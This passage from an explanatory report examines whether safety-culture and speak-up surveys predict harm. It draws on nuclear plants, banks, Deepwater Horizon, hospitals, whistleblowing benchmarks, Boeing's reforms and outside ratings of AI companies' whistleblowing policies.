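Here r₀ is the score's correlation with performance in the year of the survey, r₁ is its correlation with performance in the next year, and s is the correlation between the two years' performance. Suppose s is 0.5. For emergency shutdowns, the correlation shrinks from −0.27 to −0.11, so the score adds little to what a manager could learn by counting shutdowns in the survey year. For complaints to the regulator, it shrinks only from −0.36 to −0.30. The true values of s may differ, but any company that says its survey predicts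 incidents should run this check.

The link with complaints is the most relevant to a speak-up index. Sites where staff were less willing to raise concerns had more complaints to the regulator in the following year (a correlation of −0.38). The link was stronger for questioning attitude (−0.48), which includes whether people promptly report conditions that can affect nuclear safety. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff who complain to the regulator may have less confidence in the plant's own process. That would fit the pattern among whistleblowers, many of whom reported internally before going outside.

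Personal responsibility was the least useful factor. Its items included "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7. When nearly everyone strongly agrees, the answers do little to distinguish good plants from bad ones. Risk-awareness surveys often include similar statements about a person's own duties, and an AI company could easily average 4.7 out of 5 on them without learning anything.

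Of the 11 measures, only workplace accidents had no significant link to the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues also say that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, and that nobody knows whether their results apply in other industries.

### Misconduct in banks

Bank misconduct differs from most accidents because somebody usually chooses it, and the bank may profit. Researchers in this field measure risk climate, which is staff's shared view of how much priority their organisation gives to managing risk. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, used a scale from Macquarie University in Australia to examine 113 business units in three major banks. The scale later settled into four factors:

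- whether the organisation genuinely values risk management
- whether people deal with risks before they become problems
- whether people avoid problems by ignoring, playing down or excusing them
- whether the immediate manager sets a good example

Researchers later surveyed staff at three financial institutions to test whether these four factors were linked to misconduct that benefits the employer, such as misleading a customer. Only avoidance was consistently linked to it. The belief that colleagues mostly look after themselves was associated with more misconduct at all three institutions. Averaging the four factors into one risk-climate score would have diluted avoidance, the best indicator of this misconduct among them.

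This evidence is weaker than the nuclear study's because staff reported on both the climate and the misconduct. Someone who has misled customers may prefer to think that everyone at the bank excuses it. Comparing climate scores with complaints or disciplinary records would avoid this bias, although a bank where people ignore problems will probably also record fewer of them.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has run its own risk-culture survey of staff at the firms it oversees. Asking every firm the same questions lets a supervisor compare them and stops firms from choosing flattering wording. A low score is a reason to look more closely at a firm, but it isn't evidence that misconduct will follow. APRA is unusually well placed to test whether low scores predict misconduct, because it can compare the scores of many firms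 with what it later learns about them.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the Macondo well and leased the rig from Transocean. From 12 to 16 March that year, the inspection firm Lloyd's Register had surveyed Transocean's crew on the rig about safety culture. Two inspectors held focus groups and interviewed at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites The New York Times.

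Transocean had commissioned the survey as part of a review of four rigs and staff on shore. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the disaster for the US government, reports that the reviewers found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". They also found that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% said there were not always enough people to do the work safely.

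Press reports describe the figure on reprisals differently. Reuters (2010) reported that fewer than half of the workers felt they could report actions leading to a risky situation without reprisal. A worker who feels safe reporting may still know that others are afraid to, so asking workers about their own fear is different from asking about fear among their coworkers. Without knowing which question was asked, readers can't tell from the percentage how bad the result was.

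In its summary, Lloyd's Register noted that the figure seemed to contradict the reviewers' impression of trust on the rig, and suggested that much of the fear was probably about dropped objects. One worker did write about being "petrified of dropping anything from heights" for fear of dismissal, according to a New York Times article reposted on the blog Thanks Katrina as *From a Transocean Survey* (2010). The explanation may have been right, but it made an alarming number easy to set aside. People who expect to be fired for dropping a tool may also hesitate to report a larger mistake.

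Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the survey report as saying that almost everyone felt able to raise concerns, and that these would lead to action "if this was within the immediate control of the rig". The reposted article adds that workers' fear came from decisions made in Houston, where Transocean had offices, and not from leaders on the rig. A question about whether "my supervisor" acts on concerns would probably have scored very well. Yet the National Commission traces the disaster partly to risks that BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton failed to address in the design and cementing of the well, over which a drilling crew had little control. AI staff are in a similar position if their manager fixes every bug but has no say over the launch date.

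The crew's main problem may have been failing to recognise danger rather than being afraid to speak up about it. The Commission's list of Transocean's mistakes includes poor monitoring of the well and a failure to divert gas away from the rig in the first minutes of the blowout. The survey report also found that crews "don't always know what they don't know" and probably believed they were aware of all the hazards when they weren't. If the crew had rated their own risk awareness from 1 to 5, the average could well have been high.

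It isn't clear that managers had the final survey report before the explosion, and five weeks was too short to change a culture anyway. But it wasn't the only warning:

- British inspectors had examined four of Transocean's North Sea rigs the year before and described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*.
- A separate equipment assessment found that important parts of the blowout preventer, which is supposed to seal a well in an emergency, had not had a full inspection since 2000. Guidelines call for one every three to five years, as Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports.
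- BP and Transocean had both had near misses with lessons that could have helped at Macondo, according to Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

The rig's injury record looked much better. A Transocean spokesman said that the rig had gone seven years without an accident serious enough to cost a worker time off, as the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* notes. According to Insurance Journal (2012), US Chemical Safety Board investigators later criticised this way of judging safety, saying that the companies and regulators had concentrated on things like falls and dropped objects when they should have looked at the potential for catastrophe. They recommended tracking checks on safety-critical equipment and how crews respond when they begin to lose control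 of a well.

The survey identified fear of reprisal, decisions outside the crew's control, and overconfidence about hazards, which is what can reasonably be expected of a survey. All three deserved a follow-up, and the people who read the results bear more of the blame, including the reviewers who explained away the figure on reprisals. Still, it would be wrong to say that the 46% figure predicted the blowout. If the other three rigs had similar results, the score didn't distinguish the rig that exploded from the others. The survey also covered only Transocean's staff, who made up 79 of the 126 people on board on the day of the blowout, so it left out the companies that made many of the decisions.

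### Disasters too rare to count

The same difficulty applies to every disaster blamed on culture. Morrow and colleagues list several for which investigators named weak safety culture as a cause, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Investigators look for a weak culture after a disaster and usually find one. They rarely look as hard at similar sites that had no disaster, so we can't tell from their reports how often a weak culture leads to one.

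Testing statistically whether culture scores predict severe accidents would require an unacceptably large number of accidents. Suppose that AI companies have, on average, a 1% chance of a severe accident each year, and that accidents are three times as likely at the fifth of companies with the lowest culture scores as at the rest. The yearly risk is then about 2.1% for low-scoring companies and 0.7% for the others. About 98% of the low-scoring companies would have no severe accident in a given year, and their managers could cite this as proof that the score was wrong.

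Researchers would need about 28 severe accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect this strong. With ten companies, it would take about 280 years for that many to occur. Accidents would come sooner if AI became more dangerous, but the early data would then be about a different technology.

Researchers therefore count more frequent events that might come before a disaster, as the nuclear study did with emergency shutdowns. This works only if those events share causes with the disaster. Transocean's years without lost-time accidents came from preventing a different kind of accident from the disaster.

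### What could carry over to AI labs

The finding most likely to hold in an AI lab is that managers' commitment to safety matters. Staff in any industry notice whether managers delay work when a safety problem appears, and an engineer who has seen them ignore one has less reason to look for the next. A lab could reasonably ask staff about this even without its own evidence. The result on avoidance in banks may also carry over. An engineer who softens a test result so that a model can launch on time is breaking the rules for the company's benefit, much like a banker who misleads a customer to meet a sales target.

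The correlations probably won't be the same size in AI. An injured worker and their colleagues know about the injury at once, but an AI model may harm strangers months after release, and the engineers who trained it may never hear of it. Accidents therefore affect culture scores less and are harder to count. Unexpected events are also harder to interpret. Nuclear plants follow settled procedures, so an unplanned shutdown is clearly a bad sign, whereas unexpected behavior from an AI model during a test may mean that the test was a good one.

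The nuclear study also had 63 sites with standard records, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. A large lab could instead compare its own teams, if enough people on each team answered to give a reliable average score. It should compare teams that do similar work, since a team that tests dangerous capabilities will have more incidents than one that designs the app, however good its culture is.

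Culture scores become less predictive over time, which may be a bigger problem for AI companies than for older industries. In the studies of later injuries, the average follow-up was about nine months, mostly in industries whose work changes slowly. An AI lab can release several models and reorganise its safety teams in that time, so a score from January would be a weak basis for approving a launch in October.

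## Checking the survey against reporting records, and setting targets

Culture scores predict harm only modestly, so a company should compare them with its records of what staff reported and what happened next. These records cover behaviour rather than opinion, so they can help expose false survey answers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run a reporting channel that produces such records, and the EU's Code treats active use of these channels as a sign of a healthy culture.

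### Reporting records and benchmarks

| Record | How to calculate it | Benchmark for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns per 100 staff | reports ÷ staff × 100 | 1.65 |
| Share made anonymously | anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 55% |
| Share substantiated | reports that investigators found at least partly correct ÷ reports on which they reached a conclusion | 44% |
| Days to close | median number of days from receiving a report to closing the case | 28 |
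| Retaliation complaints | reports that allege retaliation ÷ all reports | 1.2% |
| Near misses | number of events that could have caused harm but did not | – |

The benchmarks come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The retaliation figure is a share of all reports, and the others are medians across organisations. NAVEX sells hotline software and tailored benchmarking to these organisations, so it benefits when companies track more reports and want to compare themselves with others. Its anonymity figure is close to the 56% reported by Safecall (2026), another hotline operator.

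The benchmark for the number of concerns fits small companies badly. NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least 10 reports in the year. For the invented company with 400 staff, 10 reports would be 2.5 per 100 staff, well above the median, so NAVEX's sample leaves out companies of that size with fewer reports. Region also matters, because North America accounts for 82% of the reports and NAVEX (2025) gives a figure of only 0.67 per 100 staff for Europe in 2024.

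At the median rate, the invented company would receive about 7 reports a year, though chance could put the number anywhere from 2 to 13. Almost half the reports in the dataset are about workplace conduct, such as incivility or discrimination. Only 0.69% are about product quality and safety, so the company would average one such report every 22 years. An AI developer should hope for far more of these reports and has to count them separately from complaints about colleagues.

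A company's reporting rate also depends on what it counts as a report. Organisations that record concerns from every source, including conversations with managers, have a median of 2.36 reports per 100 staff, compared with 1.06 for those that count only their hotline and web form. A company could therefore double its rate just by recording the concerns managers already hear.

The other records are ambiguous as well:

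- **Anonymity.** A high share may come from fear, or from a web form that makes anonymity easy. The median is 71% for web reports and 50% for hotline calls.
- **Substantiation.** NAVEX generally regards a high share as a good sign. But staff who report only what they can prove will produce a high share too, and a vague early warning might never count as substantiated.
- **Speed.** The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in a year, perhaps because cases became more complex. A fast closure can also be misleading. NAVEX warns that many cases closed on the same day have only moved to another department, which is still investigating.
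- **Retaliation.** Investigators substantiated 16% of these complaints. Some of the rest may have been unfounded, but retaliation is also hard to prove when the employer can give another reason for a dismissal. People who fear retaliation may not report it either, so a low number of complaints is weak reassurance.

An AI company also has to define a near miss for itself. One reasonable definition is a case in which a model gets past one safeguard before another stops it.

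### More recorded errors in better-led hospital units

A rise in reports can be good or bad news. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in those whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

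Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to interview and observe the staff, without telling him what she had found. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse who had made an error in a more punitive unit said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that this willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

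In a hypothetical example, an open unit makes 40 errors and records 75% of them, so its count is 30. A punitive unit makes 60 errors and records 5% of them, so its count is 3. The open unit looks ten times worse even though it made fewer errors.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors went undetected, so it can't show that the better-led units were safer. Some may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But the second researcher's independent observations make Edmondson's explanation more credible, and that explanation is reason enough not to treat a low error count as proof of safety.

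A company can get a clearer measure by looking for incidents itself:

share reported = incidents that the audit found and staff had already reported ÷ all incidents that the audit found

Suppose an audit of an AI company's test logs finds 20 cases of unsafe behaviour by a model, 8 of which staff had already reported. The share reported is 40%, and a higher share is better whether the number of incidents is rising or falling. The audit will miss anything the logs don't contain, but it doesn't rely on staff to come forward.

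### Comparing confidence with reports

The table combines a team's speak-up confidence with its number of reports. "High" and "many" are relative to teams that do similar work.

| | Many reports | Few reports |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Staff probably use the channel freely, but the team may also have many problems. **Check** whether the same problems return after managers say they have fixed them. | The team may have few problems, fail to recognise them, or give false answers in the survey. **Check** the logs for incidents that nobody reported. |
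| **Low confidence** | The problems may be serious enough to overcome fear, or earlier reports may have gone badly. **Check** what happened to those reports and to the people who made them. | Staff are probably keeping quiet. **Check** through outside interviews, including with people who have left, and then audit the logs. |

At the invented company, only 3 of the 12 people who test models for dangerous capabilities would be comfortable reporting a severe risk. If the team had filed nine reports in a year, that would not prove the survey wrong, because people can report despite their fear, as many of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker did. If seven of the nine reports had gone unanswered, that would explain the low confidence.

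High confidence with few reports is the easiest combination to misread, because both numbers look good. If the audit finds unreported incidents, someone should ask the people who saw them whether they thought anything was wrong. Those who didn't recognise the danger need training. If others recognised it and kept quiet, their team's high confidence score is suspect. Some may have told their manager informally, in which case the only problem is a gap in the company's records.

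### The argument for a target

Some companies will want to go further and set a target for the speak-up score, with bonuses for managers who reach it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The score tracks culture.
2. Managers can change culture.
3. Pressure on the score changes the culture and not just the answers.
4. The improvement is worth more than the honest data that the company loses.
5. Therefore the company should make the score a target.

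There is fair evidence that scores track culture when a company averages them over large groups. In the study of American nuclear plants, for example, sites with better scores tended to have better operating records. But this evidence comes mostly from research surveys that did not affect anyone's pay, so it doesn't show that the link would hold once managers had money at stake.

Edmondson's study gives some support to the claim that managers can change culture, because units of the same hospital differed greatly depending on who ran them. But a team leader can't make executives read a report or delay a launch. If only 45% of staff expect the company to act on a severe risk, the cause may lie several levels above the team. A bonus for the team leader then rewards a result that the leader has no honest way to achieve. The company could instead set the target for the executives who make those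 decisions, but a yearly bonus would still be a poor fit because culture changes slowly.

The third premise is the weakest. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A manager could raise the speak-up score by spending a hundred hours following up old concerns, or by taking a minute to mention that a poor result will cost the whole team its bonus. Both might add five points, and nobody could tell from the score which had happened. Managers can also time the survey to follow good news, or encourage their harshest critics to move to another team.

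Defenders of targets can reply that some managers will choose the honest way, and that this is better than no improvement. Whether it is depends on what the company would have done without a target. Suppose that staff are afraid to speak up in 5 of its 20 teams:

| | Teams the company fixes | Teams it knows about but hasn't fixed | Teams it doesn't know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target, management acts on results | 2 | 2 | 1 |
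| No target, management ignores results | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Target | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In the example, the target prompts two managers to improve their teams and three to influence the answers, so the company can no longer identify two of the frightened teams. A target helps only if management would have ignored the results of an honest survey. But executives who ignore bad results are also likely to accept good ones without asking how managers achieved them.

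### Better things to reward

Supporters of targets have proposed having an outside organisation run the survey, but managers can still pressure staff beforehand. They have also proposed using several measures, which makes cheating harder because a manager would have to influence the survey, the reporting records and the audit at once. Targets for the number of reports need care, since a target for more reports invites trivial ones and a target for fewer encourages silence.

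The most promising safeguard is to reward how managers respond to concerns. For example, a bonus could depend on the share of concerns that receive a reasoned answer within 30 days. Managers could send quick, empty replies, so an outside reviewer would have to read a sample of the answers and ask the people who raised the concerns whether their reasons were addressed. This is more work than averaging a survey, but the obvious way to earn the bonus is to answer concerns properly. The company can then set no target for the speak-up score and use it to check whether better responses are making people more confident about speaking up.

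### What the panel found at Boeing

The aircraft manufacturer Boeing has tried many of these measures under close scrutiny. In 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, it launched Speak Up, a confidential and anonymous channel for concerns about safety and quality. Congress later ordered an independent expert review. The findings appeared in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. A month earlier, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, had come off a Boeing 737-9 in flight.

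The panel studied seven staff surveys and more than 4,000 pages of documents, and held over 250 interviews. Its findings included:

- Many employees could not show that they knew about the company's safety culture efforts. Boeing counted how many people completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned.
- Managers who decided on pay and promotions could also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report because they feared retaliation.
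- Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter those reports into the safety system.
- Boeing had a dashboard of safety KPIs, but few employees knew about it, and neither did some managers.

Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so the panel may not have heard everything. The panel recommended measuring staff awareness at each site, running regular culture surveys and bringing in outside assessors. None of its 53 recommendations sets a target score for such a survey or ties pay to such a score.

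Boeing already tied some pay to safety. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, or roughly $4,300 of a $100,000 award. A share that small probably did little to change behaviour in either direction. Executives also had to complete safety training to receive their long-term awards, a condition that rewards attendance.

### The growth in Speak Up reports

Reports through Speak Up have since risen sharply:

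| Period | Reports compared with a year earlier or with 2023 |
|---|---|
| Year covered by the 2023 safety report | Twice as many as the year before |
| January and February 2024 | More than 6 times the same months of 2023 |
| All of 2024 | 3.2 times the 2023 total |
| All of 2025 | Nearly 4 times the 2023 total |

The figures come from Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and from its Speak Up web page. The web page attributes the increase to growing trust. At the time, AirInsight asked in *The Daily Boeing* (2024) whether the increase came from a better culture or from worry after the accident.

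The timing suggests that worry played a large part at first. If reports in 2023 were spread evenly over the year, as many came in during January and February 2024 as in all of 2023. For the rest of 2024, reports came in at no more than about 2.6 times the 2023 rate. But the number rose again in 2025, so the increase was more than a brief reaction.

Trust may be one reason for the lasting rise, since Boeing stopped assigning reports to the direct manager of the person who made them and now shows people the status of their reports. Boeing also urged staff to use the channel, and some may have reported concerns there that they used to raise with a manager. The count alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. Reports had also doubled before the door plug came off, so a rising count did not guarantee that the company was catching its most serious problems.

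A survey of Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf is better evidence of improvement. An outside company ran it with FAA oversight, and 67% of the more than 900 people invited in 2024 responded. Of those who responded, 8.9% said they had perceived interference with their work in the past year, down from 12.1% in 2023 and 13.9% in 2022. If about 600 people answered each time, the fall since 2022 is larger than chance would usually produce. The question is useful because it covers a specific experience in a specific period, and an AI company could ask its model evaluators the same thing. More than 99% knew how to report interference or where to find out, so that item can show almost no further progress.

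### The indicators for the regulator

After the accident, the FAA told Boeing to choose KPIs with limits that trigger corrective action, according to the US Department of Transportation. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) lists six that are still in use:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
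- parts shortages per day
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
- quality faults per aircraft found shortly before delivery

The six metrics describe the state of production, not whether staff feel safe to speak up, and only the proficiency figure comes close to measuring risk awareness. They therefore depend less on what frightened people are willing to say, but some can still be manipulated. For example, a mechanic can reduce rework hours by not recording a defect. Unfinished jobs are a better target, because the simplest way to reduce them is to keep the aircraft in the factory until the work is done. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* reports that unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory has fallen by 50% since March 2024.

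In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Later that year the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, visited Boeing and saw progress, but said the company still needed "a fundamental cultural shift", according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Boeing says it has completed or made substantial progress on every action it planned in response to the panel.

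Most of the later evidence comes from Boeing itself, and some of the figures depend on definitions. The company's ethics office received 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, and 3,324 of them contained enough information to investigate. Boeing puts the substantiated share at 42%, close to NAVEX's median. If that is a share of the 3,324, it is 30% of all requests. Boeing also counts 120 reports of workplace hazards for every recorded injury. That ratio would rise if staff reported more hazards, but also if they hid more injuries.

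In a staff survey in November 2025, 76% of employees said they felt engaged, up 8 points since February. This is weak evidence about whether they would speak up, because someone can feel engaged and still be afraid to report a defect.

Boeing also now bases annual bonuses for more than 100,000 employees on a single company-wide score, which gives any one manager little reason to influence a team's answers. Individual performance ratings also affect rewards, and they depend partly on whether employees live up to the company's values, which include "Speak up". That could encourage people to raise concerns, but the manager who rates them could be someone who did not want to hear those concerns. An outside analyst could test whether speaking up lowers ratings by comparing the later ratings of people who filed reports under their own names with those of similar colleagues who did not.

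## Rating an AI company's culture from outside

Boeing's review panel could question staff and read internal surveys. Outsiders who rate AI companies have no such access, so they read what a company publishes, send it questions that it may ignore, and collect press reports and court cases. Two nonprofits have published detailed ratings based on this kind of evidence.

### SaferAI's culture score

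In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the ratings. On each criterion, a company scores 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps.

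The culture score is the average of three criteria: tone from the top, risk culture in the narrow sense, and speak-up culture. xAI scored 50%, 50% and 75% on these, so its culture score is 58%.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
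| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight companies score 10% or below on risk culture, and seven score that low on speak-up culture. The paper's summary says eight for speak-up culture as well, which is inconsistent with OpenAI's score of 25%.

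Culture makes up only 2.5% of a company's overall rating, because it counts for 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that raised its speak-up culture score from 0% to 90% would gain 30 points on culture but only 0.75 points overall. xAI comes second on culture, yet its overall score of 16% is below the median of 18%. Anyone interested in culture therefore needs to see the separate scores.

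### The commitments behind the scores

Anthropic earned its 90% with several promises. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees it. The company committed to a policy that protects them from retaliation and lets them go to the board if the report is about that officer. It was also the only company in the group to promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

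The Emirati company G42 also scored 90%. Its employees can report possible breaches anonymously, and it promises that these reports will be "promptly addressed". These measures are relevant both to the fear of speaking up and to the belief that doing so is futile. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so this score deserves more caution than the others.

Microsoft's 75% reflects its existing reporting channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI's 75% reflects its whistleblower protections, which also cover reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise not to retaliate.

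Most of these promises cover breaches of the framework, so even a 90% score doesn't show whether an evaluator could safely say the framework itself is wrong.

NVIDIA scores highest on risk culture, at 75%. It describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. xAI's score of 50% is more doubtful. The company says it may survey employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such forecasts could help it prepare for new risks, but they would not show whether an engineer feels able to object to a launch.

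If another rater gave xAI 25% for this, its culture score would fall from 58% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators may disagree, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so readers can judge for themselves.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence. The Institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, the fourth, came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Three of them concern whistleblowing, which here includes reports inside the company:

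- **Policy transparency** is how much of the whistleblowing policy outsiders can read.
- **Policy quality** is the average of five groups of items, 29 items in all, each scored from 0 to 10. Most come from international standards. Others are specific to AI, such as protection for staff who report that the company deceived outside evaluators.
- **Reporting culture and track record** is whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect action. The evidence includes known cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' statements, leaks and departures over safety.

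The Institute gathered public information up to 3 June 2026 and asked the nine companies, rather than their staff, to answer a questionnaire with 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Five companies replied, but one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, skipped the whistleblowing questions. The Institute gave a score of 0 to any policy-quality item on which it found no information.

A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each panel member gives a single letter grade for governance, which covers both the whistleblowing indicators and the company's legal structure, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. Two reviewers who agree on every fact can therefore give different grades. The Institute averages the grades and keeps individual ones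 confidential, so readers cannot find out why they differ.

The new edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had each received a D in the 2025 edition, published seven months earlier. Their lower grades are weak evidence that speaking up has become harder at these companies, because the new edition lists no new whistleblowing cases at any of the three. Other things had also changed between editions: two of the eight reviewers had left and one had joined, xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire, and SpaceX had bought xAI.

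The scores for individual policy items are more informative than the grades. Only OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. Only Anthropic got full marks for a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other. In practice, large developers need such a system to comply with California's SB 53. A score of 0 may mean only that a company has not described its system. No company scored above 0 for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends.

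### Where the two ratings disagree

Five companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | SaferAI, speak-up culture | AI Safety Index, policy quality (out of 10) | AI Safety Index, governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank Google DeepMind and xAI in opposite order, mainly because they read different documents. SaferAI counts only what is in the safety framework. It therefore gave OpenAI no credit for its separate published whistleblowing policy, which has detailed protections against retaliation, while the Institute gave it considerable credit. Google's score of 5.6 is based largely on its questionnaire answers, because its full policy is not public. For xAI, the Institute had to use answers from the previous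 edition and counted any gaps as zeros.

A company could quote whichever rating suits it. xAI could truthfully say that it has the second-best culture score of twelve AI companies, and a critic could reply that it failed on governance. Neither rating is based on asking xAI's staff whether they feel safe to speak up.

### Frameworks that have changed

Ratings of documents also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, and gave it 90% for speak-up culture. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3, which dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally, a change Anthropic explained at length in public. The 90% score may not apply to version 3.

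Two other companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and the scores reflect the newer texts. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, none of them about speaking up. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three councils that oversee its framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", which would be less useful to an employee who wants to take a concern to the people in charge.

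Meta's 0% may also need revising. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a process for employees to report breaches of its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework confidentially and, if they choose, anonymously. OpenAI updated its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. SaferAI had revised its ratings by July 2026, so any quoted score should include the date and the version of the framework.

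### Documents and beliefs

The main objection to both ratings is that they assess documents and public events, while speak-up confidence is a belief held by staff. The invented company could score 90% for speak-up culture by copying Anthropic's promises into its own framework, even if most of its testing team remained uncomfortable reporting a severe risk.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may "overrate Providers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through" and underrate companies that do more than they write down. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The Future of Life Institute likewise accepts that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

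The Institute does look at behaviour, but only when it becomes public. Meta's record looks bad partly because the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about it. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. If all of a company's former staff obeyed such agreements, its record would look clean.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at these companies, while others noted the lack of incidents. As with the quiet team, the absence of cases is ambiguous. The Institute also counts having few leaks as good practice, reasoning that the company must be resolving problems internally, but fear of dismissal prevents leaks too.

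Some of the known cases have nothing to do with AI risk. At Google, a sales employee reported a manager for boasting to clients about sex, and a tribunal judge dismissed her claims of retaliation. In 2021, Alibaba fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Such cases may still affect what staff expect to happen if they complain, but they are weak evidence of how either company would treat a warning about a model.

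Defenders of the ratings can reply that outsiders can check a written commitment but not a belief. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by the next edition the Institute could read and score it. Anthropic's old framework also promised a route to the board for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Institute gave the published policy 0 out of 10 on providing a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The score does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because the two requirements differ, but anyone can check the published policy.

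Some commitments may be enforceable, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Rating documents also avoids one weakness of staff surveys, which is that employees may be too afraid to answer honestly.

The reply is convincing for facts such as whether a channel exists, who receives the reports and whether staff can stay anonymous. It is much less convincing for promises not to retaliate, because outsiders often cannot tell why a company dismissed someone, as in the disputes at OpenAI. Staff may also know things that aren't in any document. *AI Companies*, by the whistleblower nonprofit AIWI, reports a former insider's claim that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. A practice like that could keep people from using a policy that scores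 10 out of 10.

Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. Staff have one less reason to feel safe if their company has not promised in writing to protect people who report concerns, but a written promise doesn't show that they feel safe, so someone still has to ask them.

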